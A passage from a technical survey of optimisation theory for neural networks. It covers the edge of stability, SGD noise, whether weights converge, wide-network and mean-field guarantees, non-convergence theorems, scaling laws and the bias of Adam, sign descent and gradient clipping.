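and the centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of a swing. If the sharpness is too high, x grows, and the larger swings push the centre towards flatter regions. The sharpness settles near 2/η as a result. The model also reproduces the overshoot in sharpness and the spikes in the loss when training first reaches the edge, which the central flow averages away. Marion does not claim that his derivation holds for every loss. On a quadratic, for instance, the curvature is fixed and the swings have nothing to reduce.

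These models still leave open whether the actual, swinging weights have an objective of their own. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, work with a promising candidate, a function of two settings of the weights:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

The function is stationary exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. From it they derived both the central flow and rod flow, a model that averages out individual oscillations but keeps the slower cycles in sharpness. In rod flow, the midpoint of w and w′ moves to decrease the function, while the distance between them changes to increase it. The function therefore need not steadily increase or decrease, so it does not provide the missing Lyapunov function.

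Regis and Chewi also found that rounding errors affect when the sharpness stops rising. Before training reaches the edge, every step shrinks the component of the motion along the sharpest direction. In exact arithmetic, this component would become so small that it would take a long time to grow back once the sharpness passed 2/η. In their experiments, rounding kept it at around 10⁻⁸, so it took much less time to grow large enough to stop the sharpness from rising.

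### Mini-batches

Most networks are trained with SGD, where the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise to the mechanism above. For the sharpness to hold steady, the average of x² must equal 2α/β, where β is the squared length of ∇S (leaving out any part along the sharpest direction). Gradient noise makes the swings larger, so they reach this size before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The sharpness then settles below 2/η by about

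ηβs²/(4α),

where s² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Halving the batch size roughly doubles s² and therefore the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with the gaps they measured in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. They also proved a version of the theorem of Damian and colleagues for SGD, but only for small noise and a limited number of steps. The formula itself also depends on an approximation that treats the swings and the sharpness as independent.

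Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a quantity they call batch sharpness hovers around 2/η under SGD, whatever the batch size. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss in the direction of that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches. In a direction with curvature 2/η, a gradient step leaves the loss unchanged to second order, so at this level a typical step no longer lowers even the loss of the mini-batch that produced it. Their experiments mostly used fixed learning rates and standard networks, and they explored very large-scale training less.

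SGD thus seems to have its own edge of stability, but nobody has yet derived a central flow for it, which Cohen and colleagues list as an open question. The kind of training engineers mostly use therefore has no comparable averaged path along which the loss is known to fall.

### Whether the weights settle

Some networks have no stationary point to converge to. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which divide a list of numbers by its length or by a similar measure of size. If ζ denotes the weights just before such a layer, multiplying ζ by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. Engineers often also add weight decay, γ‖w‖², to the loss. Ahn and colleagues give a short proof that the two are incompatible with a stationary point:

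1. Stretching or shrinking ζ does not change the data part of the loss, so the gradient of that part with respect to ζ is at right angles to ζ.
2. The gradient of the penalty with respect to ζ is 2γζ, which points along ζ.
3. The two gradients are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel. Their sum is zero only if ζ = 0, where the normalisation would divide by zero.

Engineers add a small constant to the divisor to prevent this. Stationary points can then exist, but Ahn and colleagues point out that they occur only where the normalised numbers are about as small as the constant, and that the loss there is extremely sharp. Gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate would not converge to them.

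Let g be the gradient of the data part with respect to ζ. Since g is perpendicular to ζ, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of ζ after a full-batch step as (1 − 2ηγ)²‖ζ‖² + η²‖g‖². Weight decay shortens ζ and the data gradient lengthens it. The length holds steady only if ‖g‖² is about 4γ‖ζ‖²/η, so g cannot vanish while ζ keeps its length. If g became too small, ζ would shrink, and g would grow again because halving ζ doubles g.

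Gradients also fail to vanish in experiments. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They followed a standard schedule, dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). In each period the training loss levelled off, but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. To check whether the run was too short, they trained for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They saw no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and the gradient still had not shrunk. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradients. Kinks in ReLU cannot fully explain these results, because Transformer-XL, a language model without them, showed the same pattern more strongly.

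This does not happen in every network. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient can go to zero on CIFAR-10. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) also found that, with well-performing optimisers, the gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and when training the language model BERT. It hardly shrank when training GPT-2, another language model, and it grew on ImageNet, although the optimisers were still making steady progress. The length of the gradient, which the convergence rates in the previous section bound, is therefore a poor measure of progress in some large tasks.

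Zhang and colleagues propose studying the distribution of the weights over time instead of their final position. They illustrate this with the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which has a smoothness constant of 100. Gradient descent converges to a point with η = 0.01, but with η = 0.04 it ends up jumping among a few points, and the loss keeps changing while its average over time converges. For networks, they prove that the time-averaged change in the training loss tends to zero, without assuming a smoothness constant. This guarantee is weak, since it does not show that the loss is low and it holds in any run whose loss stays bounded, because the average change over T steps is the total change divided by T.

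A network's performance can be more stable than its weights. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, each from different starting weights (*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, 2022). The weights kept moving and took very different paths, but the four classifiers' accuracy on test images settled into the same range.

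Engineers usually lower the learning rate η towards the end of training, which makes the weights settle. Lowering it reduces the swings and raises the limit 2/η, so the loss often drops. But the weights can stop moving without reaching a stationary point, because a learning rate that shrinks fast enough stops them almost anywhere.

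## Whether training reaches the lowest possible loss

The weights may settle at a stationary point where the loss is well above the lowest that any setting of the weights can achieve. Claim 3, that training ends at a global minimum, therefore holds for only some networks. In the theorems proved so far, whether it holds depends largely on whether the network can fit its training data exactly.

### The worst case

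*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1992) proves that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete for a network of three neurons, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

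Networks with ReLU neurons are no easier to train to the lowest possible loss. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, considered networks with two inputs, two outputs and one layer of ReLU neurons in between. Deciding whether such a network can fit its data exactly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a solution in real numbers. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃ℝ-complete, and researchers widely believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete. Some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights such as √2, so a computer that rounds its weights cannot reach the minimum, though it may come close enough for practical purposes.

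Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had already proved this degree of hardness for networks with a specially designed pattern of connections. They conjectured that it also holds when every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer, and Bertschinger and colleagues later proved this for ReLU networks.

These proofs construct data sets that encode a hard equation, and real data may be nothing like them. Bertschinger and colleagues compare training with the art gallery problem, the problem of finding the fewest guards who can watch over a gallery of a given shape. That problem is also ∃ℝ-complete, but specialised methods solve it well in practice. The hardness disappears if a network has more hidden neurons than examples. Such a network can fit any data in which no input has two different answers, so the answer to the decision problem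 is always yes. But the existence of suitable weights does not imply that gradient descent finds them.

### Getting past saddles

Saddles are one thing that might stop training from reaching the lowest possible loss. In the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)², gradient descent reached the saddle at u = v = 0 only from starts on the line v = −u. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* for strict saddles, which are saddles whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. If the loss has a smoothness constant K and the learning rate is below 1/K, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle.

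Gradient descent steps magnify any displacement from a saddle along a direction of negative curvature. At the saddle of the two-weight network, the curvature in one direction is −2, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1.2. A displacement of one millionth takes about 76 steps to grow to around 1.

Gradient descent can take far longer to escape if there are many saddles. Du, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed functions on which it passes a series of saddles and takes several times as many steps to leave each one as it took to leave the one before. The total number of steps grows exponentially with the number of weights, even from an ordinary random start. Adding a little random noise to the steps removes the exponential delay.

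At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and gradient descent can get stuck. For example, the loss x³ is flat at x = 0, but has neither a minimum nor a maximum there. Small steps from any positive x lead to this point, although the loss is lower at every negative x. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. One of its examples is ½(xyz − 1)², the loss of a three-layer network with one weight per layer. All second derivatives of this loss are zero at the origin, and near the origin the loss changes mainly by −xyz. On a sphere around the origin, −xyz has 14 stationary points. At each one where −xyz is zero or positive, moving slightly in some direction along the sphere makes it smaller. This is enough to prove that gradient flow avoids the origin from almost every start.

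The proof requires the stationary directions to be isolated. In linear networks with several neurons per layer, these directions often form continuous families, because rotating a hidden layer can leave the output unchanged. Achour and colleagues conjecture that the requirement is unnecessary. Even without it, avoiding saddles is not enough for claim 3 if the loss has local minima that are not global.

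### Very wide networks

Gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss if a network is wide enough. The proof follows the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let u be the list of its predictions on the n training examples and y the list of correct answers, so that the loss is ½‖u − y‖². Let J be the table of derivatives of the predictions, with one row for each example and one column for each weight. Under gradient flow, the weights move according to dw/dt = −Jᵀ(u − y), and the predictions therefore follow

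du/dt = J dw/dt = −H(u − y), where H = JJᵀ.

Each entry of H is the dot product of two examples' gradients, which measures how much correcting the prediction on one example changes the prediction on the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays at or above some λ > 0, then

d/dt ‖u − y‖² = −2(u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≤ −2λ‖u − y‖²,

so the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt). It falls to a millionth of its initial value by time 6.9/λ at the latest.

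The condition fails for the network f(x; w) = wx from the first section. Its predictions on the inputs 1 and 2 have derivatives 1 and 2 with respect to w, so H has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and eigenvalues 5 and 0. Changing the weight cannot reduce one combination of the two errors, and the loss stops at 0.1. More generally, H has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are fewer weights than predictions to fit.

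In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018), Du, Poczós and colleagues showed that the eigenvalues of H stay away from zero in a network with one wide layer of m ReLU neurons. They trained only the weights going into these neurons and divided the sum of the neurons' outputs by √m. At random initialisation, H is close to a fixed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive if no input is a multiple of another. For two inputs of length 1, λ₀ is ½ if they are perpendicular and ⅓ if they are 60 degrees apart, and it approaches zero as the angle between them approaches zero.

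H must also stay close to this matrix during training. It changes only when neurons switch on or off for some example, which requires their weights to move far enough. Because of the division by √m, the weights of each neuron move at a speed of at most √n‖u − y‖/√m. While the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀/2, the error decays exponentially, so no neuron's weights move further than

2√n‖u(0) − y‖/(λ₀√m)

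in total. If m is large enough, this distance is too short for many neurons to switch, so the eigenvalue never drops to λ₀/2 and the argument applies for the whole run. Du and colleagues proved the same for gradient descent with small finite steps.

"Large enough" here means a width of the order of n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, far more neurons than any network has had. Later proofs require much smaller widths. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists a width of order n⁴ for certain deep networks and a width of n from Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), which would be 1,000 neurons here. Both results assume smoother activation functions than ReLU, so they do not directly replace the n⁶ bound.

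### What the guarantee costs

In this proof, the network converges because its weights barely move. Making the layer 100 times wider reduces the bound on each neuron's movement tenfold. The neurons therefore respond to inputs at the end of training almost as they did at the random start. The network fits the data by combining these random responses and does not learn new features, such as an edge detector in an image classifier. In the limit of infinite width, it becomes a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this measure the neural tangent kernel, and H is the table of its values on the training examples.

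The experiments on the edge of stability suggest that ordinary networks don't train this way. If the weights barely moved, the sharpness would barely change either, because for squared error it would be close to the largest eigenvalue of H. Yet in those experiments the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η. The proof also covers random labels as well as real ones, so reaching zero training loss in this way implies nothing about how the network will perform on new data.

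In a different limit, the neurons can move. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, divided the sum of the neurons' outputs by the number of neurons instead of its square root. They treated each neuron as a particle and described the network by how the particles are distributed. The squared-error loss is convex in this distribution, though not in the weights. Combining all the neurons of two equally wide networks gives a third network whose output is the average of theirs, so its squared error is at most the average of their squared errors. Averaging the weights of the two networks neuron by neuron gives no such guarantee.

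Gradient descent can only move particles gradually, not replace one distribution with another, so convexity alone does not guarantee that it reaches the global minimum. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden found that, under further conditions, the distribution descends to the global minimum in a time that does not depend on the number of neurons. The remaining output error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. They tested this scaling on functions of up to 25 variables, but parts of their derivation are formal rather than rigorous.

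Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, rigorously derived a limit of this kind for several layers over a fixed training time. The learning rates had to differ between layers, since very wide networks would not train with equal rates. They also showed that the limiting network reaches zero loss, but only by assuming that training behaves well over long times. This approach, called mean-field theory, covers networks that learn features, but it does not yet apply to finite widths or give an explicit rate, as the kernel proof does.

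### A claim for all architectures

Jakhmola claims to have proved exponential convergence without extreme width, for almost any architecture. According to the theorem, under gradient flow from a random start, the training loss L obeys

L(t) ≤ e^(−2λ₀t)L(0)

with probability one if there are at least as many weights as predictions to fit. But λ₀ is now the smallest eigenvalue that H has at any time between 0 and some final time T. As T grows, λ₀ may shrink towards zero so fast that the bound never forces the loss below a positive level.

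A model with one weight θ and one example shows that this can happen. Let its prediction be θ³ − 3θ, which the theorem allows because it covers any polynomial, and let the answer be 10. The model fits the example exactly at θ ≈ 2.61, but from any start below θ = 1, gradient flow approaches θ = −1, where the prediction is 2 and the loss is 32. H equals 9(θ² − 1)², which is positive at every finite time but tends to zero. The inequality holds on every finite interval, but the loss does not converge to zero.

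The proof that λ₀ is positive also has a gap. Jakhmola shows that at any given time, the probability that H has a zero eigenvalue is zero. H could still have one at some moment during training, just as a falling ball passes through a height of one metre even if the probability of it being there at a time fixed in advance is zero.

The extension to ReLU fails even for a very small network. Consider the network f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c, which has four weights, trained on two examples with target outputs 0 and 2. With positive probability, the random initial weights make wx + b negative on both examples. The derivatives with respect to v, w and b are then zero, so only c changes. It moves to 1, where the loss is 1, and stays there. In the paper's experiments, the loss decays closer to exponentially as networks get larger, but these experiments cannot establish convergence from almost every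 starting point.

### Inactive neurons

Neurons that never switch on are also the basis of a theorem in the opposite direction. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) proved that as the number of weights in a deep ReLU network tends to infinity, the probability tends to one that the training loss stays strictly above its lowest attainable value throughout training. This holds for SGD, Adam and several other methods, with any sequence of learning rates.

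In a wide network, some first-layer neurons are likely to start out inactive, meaning that the quantity inside the ReLU is negative for every possible input. An inactive neuron outputs zero and its weights have zero gradient, so training never changes them. Suppose the input is a number x between 0 and 1, and each neuron computes max(0, wx + b) with w and b drawn from a standard normal distribution. A neuron is inactive if both b and w + b are negative, which has probability ⅜. Among 50 such neurons, the chance that fewer than three are inactive is about 3 in 100 million. Do and colleagues show that if the network can't fit the data exactly, putting three inactive neurons to use would allow a strictly lower loss. Training cannot activate these neurons, so it cannot reach that lower loss.

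The main conditions are that the training inputs all differ, that the starting weights are random, and that the probability that an exact fit exists tends to zero. A large enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs, so the data set must grow along with the network. The theorem fixes the number of values in each input, but this number strongly affects how likely a neuron is to be inactive on every possible input. If a neuron receives 100 values between 0 and 1 instead of one, with its weights drawn in the same way, that probability is below 10⁻¹⁸, and the layer would have to be extremely wide for this argument to apply. Neurons that are inactive only on all the training examples are more common, and training cannot change those either.

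In an earlier paper, *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) proved a similar theorem about the population loss of networks with one hidden layer. It applies, for example, when the correct answer is a curved function of the input, because a ReLU network can only produce functions made of flat pieces. They also showed that adding inactive neurons to a network at a local minimum gives a local minimum of the larger network, since small changes to the weights do not switch the new neurons on.

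These results do not contradict the theorems about very wide networks. A network with far more neurons than examples can still fit the data exactly even if a large share of its neurons are wasted. When no exact fit is possible, each additional working neuron can lower the loss a little further, so a single wasted one may be enough to miss the minimum. The mean-field results are also compatible with these findings, because their error vanishes only in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

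The theorems do not establish how far above the minimum the loss ends, so missing the minimum may also matter very little. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, bounded this gap for a simplified case with one input, one hidden layer and an increasing target function. They trained only biases, the constants added to the weighted sums. From a special random start, gradient flow reaches a stationary point with high probability, and the loss there is at most a constant times a negative power of the width. In their simulations, which trained all the weights in networks with up to five layers, SGD and Adam also avoided bad local minima and ended close to the global minimum without reaching it.

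### Language models

A language model's training loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. This loss never comes near zero, because even a perfect model cannot fully predict text. If two continuations are equally likely, for instance, the lowest possible expected loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A loss of zero would prove that training had reached the global minimum, but nobody knows the minimum for real text, so a loss of 2 might be close to it or far from it.

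The theorems above don't fill this gap. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens to predict per weight, whereas the proofs of convergence to zero loss require at least as many weights as predictions. The non-convergence theorems concern ReLU networks trained with squared error.

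Engineers rely instead on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. From more than 400 runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. The second term accounts for 0.08 of that and the third for 0.16, so a larger model or more data could lower the loss by at most 0.25 if the formula continued to hold. Developers use such formulas to predict the loss of a large training run from much smaller ones, though no theorem about gradient descent currently allows them to do this.

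The constant 1.69 is an extrapolation, not a proven minimum. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original paper and obtained 1.82 in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The formula also describes only the losses that training reached, so it can't be used to tell whether a better method could find weights with a lower loss in the same network. The fits can also be hard to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

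## Where Adam comes to rest

Engineers train most large models with Adam or a close variant rather than SGD. With exact gradients, Adam converges to a stationary point of the loss under the conditions of Ibragimov and Jentzen's theorem. With mini-batch gradients, it typically ends up somewhere else, because it divides each gradient by a number that depends on that same gradient.

### The update

Kingma and Ba proposed Adam in 2014. For each weight w it keeps two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero. At step n, let g be the derivative of the mini-batch loss with respect to w. Adam then computes the following:

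1. m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, a running average of the gradients.
2. v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², a running average of their squares.
3. m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ⁿ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ⁿ), which correct for the start at zero.
4. w ← w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε), the new weight.

The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, determine how far back the averages reach, which is roughly 1/(1 − β) steps. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, or about 10 and 1,000 steps. GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek were trained with β₂ = 0.95, or about 20 steps. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

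Multiplying all the gradients by 100 multiplies m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so the steps hardly change. A weight with small gradients can therefore move as fast as one with large gradients. At the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so every weight moves by almost exactly η, unless its gradient is close to zero.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisers behind prominent language models, including the 28 with the highest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Several developers had not disclosed theirs. All the others had used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately, so the decay is not divided by √v̂. Muon updates whole matrices of weights at once, but developers who use it still train the biases with AdamW.

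### When only the sign is left

In the simplest case, β₁ = β₂ = ε = 0, so both averages use only the current gradient g. Then m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, and the weight moves by η in the direction opposite to the sign of g. This method is called sign descent, or signSGD.

Suppose the loss is ½(w − X)², where X is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, and each step uses one random value of X. The expected loss has its minimum, 4.5, at w = 1, the mean of X. At that point the gradient w − X is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, so it averages zero, and SGD has no tendency to move away. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves w down by η nine times in ten and up by η otherwise, an average drift of −0.8η per step. The drift is the same everywhere between 0 and 10, so w goes to 0, the median of X, where the expected loss is 5.

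On average, these steps follow the gradient of a fixed function, the expected value of |w − X|, which is lowest at the median of X. Claim 1 therefore holds for the average motion, but with a different function from the one the engineer chose.

A lemma in *signSGD* (2018) shows when this goes wrong. If η is small, one step lowers the expected loss by at least about η times the sum, over all the weights, of

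|∂L/∂w|(1 − 2p),

where p is the probability that the mini-batch gradient for that weight has the wrong sign. The loss falls if every sign is right more than half the time. For w between 0 and 1 in the example, the sign is wrong nine times in ten.

Adding machines doesn't necessarily help. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) points out that if several machines each compute a gradient and vote on its sign, the majority vote is the sign of their median gradient. According to its convergence theorem, the gradient remaining at the end may be as large as a constant that depends on the gap between the median and mean gradients. In the example, this gap is 1 for every w.

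With two or more weights, sign descent can even miss a point where every example has zero loss. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives a least-squares problem where this happens. Suppose, for instance, that two examples have the losses (1.5x − 0.5y)² and (1.5y − 0.5x)², which are both zero at x = y = 0. When either loss has a nonzero gradient, its two components have opposite signs. Each step on a single example therefore raises one weight by η and lowers the other by η, so x + y never changes, and training that starts at (1, 1) cannot reach (0, 0). A full-batch step from (1, 1) would move straight towards (0, 0), because the full gradient there points directly away from it.

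### The Adam vector field

Longer averages reduce this bias without removing it. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, worked out where Adam goes instead. Imagine holding the weights fixed while Adam keeps drawing mini-batches and updating its two averages. The average step it would then take is −ηf(w), where, for each weight,

f(w) = E[ (1 − β₁)(g₀ + β₁g₁ + β₁²g₂ + …) / (√((1 − β₂)(g₀² + β₂g₁² + β₂²g₂² + …)) + ε) ].

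Here E is the average over the random draws, and g₀, g₁, g₂, … are independent mini-batch gradients at w, with the latest first. Dereich and Jentzen call this function, with the opposite sign, the Adam vector field. When the learning rate is small, the weights hardly move in the time it takes to renew Adam's running averages, so they follow the field closely and can come to rest only where it is zero.

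If the gradients are exact, all the g's are equal and f(w) = g/(|g| + ε), which is zero exactly where the gradient is zero. With noise, a rare large gradient increases the denominator just as it enters the numerator, so it counts for less than it should. In the example, the value X = 10 has too little influence, so w comes to rest below 1.

For losses like this one, with bounded data, Dereich and Jentzen proved that Adam converges with probability one to a zero of the field if the mini-batches are large enough and the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough. The distance from that zero to the true minimum is at most a constant divided by the batch size.

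A rough calculation shows where this dependence comes from. If β₁ = 0 and β₂ is close to 1, the weight comes to rest at about

mean − (1 − β₂)κ/(2σ²M),

where M is the batch size, σ² is the variance of X, and κ is the average of (X − mean)³, which measures how lopsided the data are. In the example σ² = 9 and κ = 72. With β₂ = 0.999 and a batch size of 1, w comes to rest at about 0.996, far closer to the minimum than under sign descent. With a batch size of 32, the error shrinks from 0.004 to about 0.0001. A long memory helps because one gradient then has little effect on the denominator, and larger batches help because averages of many values are less lopsided.

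If the data are symmetric, the errors on the two sides of the mean cancel and the bias disappears. Dereich and colleagues proved that, for this squared loss and data with two possible values, Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, meaning that the two values are equally likely. The theorem assumes that β₁² is less than β₂ and that the learning rate shrinks slowly, for example like 1/√n. Their proof also shows that in the symmetric case the field always points partly towards the minimum, so the squared distance to the minimum is a Lyapunov function for the averaged motion.

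Some engineers average the weights over many steps to reduce noise, but this does not remove the bias. Dereich and Jentzen (2026) showed in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* that the averaged weights also converge to a zero of the Adam vector field, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

### How large the bias is

Dereich and colleagues also bounded the error for a broader class of losses, the strongly convex ones, whose curvature stays above some positive number everywhere. Provided that the data and the weights stay bounded and the batches are large enough, the average distance from the minimum after n steps is at most

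C₁(1 − β₂)/M + C₂√ηₙ,

where ηₙ is the learning rate at step n. The second term is due to mini-batch noise, and SGD has it too. Only Adam has the first.

The constants C₁ and C₂ are unknown. If both were 1, then with β₂ = 0.95 and M = 32 the first term, the bias, would be 1/640, and it would exceed the second term only at learning rates below about 0.0000024. Most of the final learning rates that Dereich and colleagues list for language models are higher than this, though one is 0.0000008. Language models also usually train on much larger batches. At M = 1,024, the bias would exceed the second term only at learning rates below about 0.0000000024.

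This suggests that the bias is usually small compared with the noise. But the loss of a neural network is not convex, and the simulations that accompany the theorem use a single weight. Nobody seems to have measured how far the bias moves the weights of a real network or how much it raises the loss.

### Can Adam fail completely?

In 2018, Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam can converge to the worst possible point. In their example, a weight w must stay between −1 and 1, and there are n mini-batches, one with the loss nw and the others with the loss −w each. The losses add up to w, so the best value is −1. But for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam converges to w = 1 if n is large enough.

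Suppose β₂ = 0.999 and n = 20,000, and that Adam goes through the mini-batches in order. The single gradient of 20,000 moves w down by at most about 32η, because its own square dominates v. It raises v to about 400,000, which makes the next steps tiny, but this contribution decays to below 1 within about 13,000 steps. In the remaining roughly 7,000 steps of the cycle, each gradient of −1 moves w up by nearly η, so w ends the cycle thousands of η higher than it started. A larger β₂ would prevent this for n = 20,000, but the failure would return for a larger n. Reddi and colleagues showed that neither shuffling the mini-batches nor shrinking the learning rate prevents the failure.

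Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then choose a problem on which Adam fails, whereas engineers start with a problem and then tune the settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore first fix the number of mini-batches n, the smoothness constant K, and two numbers D₀ and D₁ such that the squared lengths of the mini-batch gradients add up to at most D₁‖∇L‖² + D₀. They prove that if β₁ < √β₂, β₂ is above a threshold that rises with n, and the learning rate shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, then the bound on the smallest gradient so far falls like (log T)/√T, down to a floor that vanishes as β₂ approaches 1.

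The floor is also zero if D₀ = 0, which requires all the mini-batch gradients to vanish wherever the full gradient does. A network that can fit its data exactly may satisfy this condition, and the problem above with weights x and y does satisfy it. Adam with a large enough β₂ can therefore solve that problem, although sign descent cannot. If D₀ is positive, Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of the stationary points. Zhang and colleagues observed this on a convex quadratic loss, where the gradient did not go to zero even as the learning rate shrank. Their result agrees with the bias that Dereich and colleagues found.

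Adam can diverge when β₂ is small. For any n of at least 3 and D₁ of at least 2n², Zhang and colleagues constructed a loss on which the weights, the gradients and the loss all grow without limit for a region of β₁ and β₂ values. This region expands as n grows and eventually covers every pair.

The two results are compatible because the settings can be chosen to suit the problem. Adam fails on some problem whatever its settings, but each problem that Zhang and colleagues consider has settings with which it works. Their result is closer to practice, but it does not show that Adam works with the usual settings. The theorem requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of mini-batches. For 1,000 mini-batches this limit is at most the constant times 10⁻¹⁵, whereas the default for 1 − β₂ is 10⁻³. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is necessary.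 They also assume a single smoothness constant, which ordinary networks do not have.

The evidence for using a large β₂ is stronger than the evidence for the exact threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 pairs of β₁ and β₂ on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adam did well with large β₂ and almost any β₁, while the error was about 1.4 times as large in a region where both were small. They also cite tuning results for a language model with 1.2 billion weights, for which the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 but 0.95 at 2,048 and above. This agrees with the theory, since smaller batches mean a larger n, which requires a larger β₂.

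### What happens as the learning rate shrinks

The bias also vanishes if the averages lengthen while the learning rate shrinks. In *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the Adam Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Barakat and Bianchi (2018) let η approach zero and shrink 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ in proportion to it. The averages then cover so many mini-batches that the noise cancels out. In this limit Adam follows a smooth path that approaches the stationary points of the loss, under mild conditions.

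The loss may rise at times along this path, just as a moving ball can roll uphill for a while. Barakat and Bianchi added to the loss a term proportional to m² for each weight, which acts like kinetic energy. The sum is a Lyapunov function, so it always falls, although the form of the added term changes with time and with v. They also showed that the loss never returns to its starting value, because of the corrections in line 3 of the update.

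If the learning rate does not shrink to zero, the weights do not converge. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2024) proves this for simple quadratic losses with random data and bounded batch sizes. The same is true of SGD, so the division by √v̂ is not the cause. In the example with X, SGD at a small fixed learning rate fluctuates around the true minimum, while Adam fluctuates around a slightly different point.

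### Clipping and Muon

Other methods that alter noisy gradients can be biased for the same reason. Engineers often clip gradients, shortening any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c, so that one unusual mini-batch cannot move the weights far. When SGD with clipping runs on the example with X, and c is at most 9, the clipped gradient is w nine times in ten and −c otherwise. These average to zero when 0.9w = 0.1c, so the weight comes to rest around c/9. This equals the mean when c = 9 and approaches the median as c approaches zero, as in sign descent.

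Without noise, clipping affects only how fast training converges, according to *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023). With noise of standard deviation σ, clipped SGD can come to rest as far as σ from the stationary points of the loss. If the noise is bounded, a high enough clipping threshold prevents this. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped gradient then still points downhill, even though it is biased.

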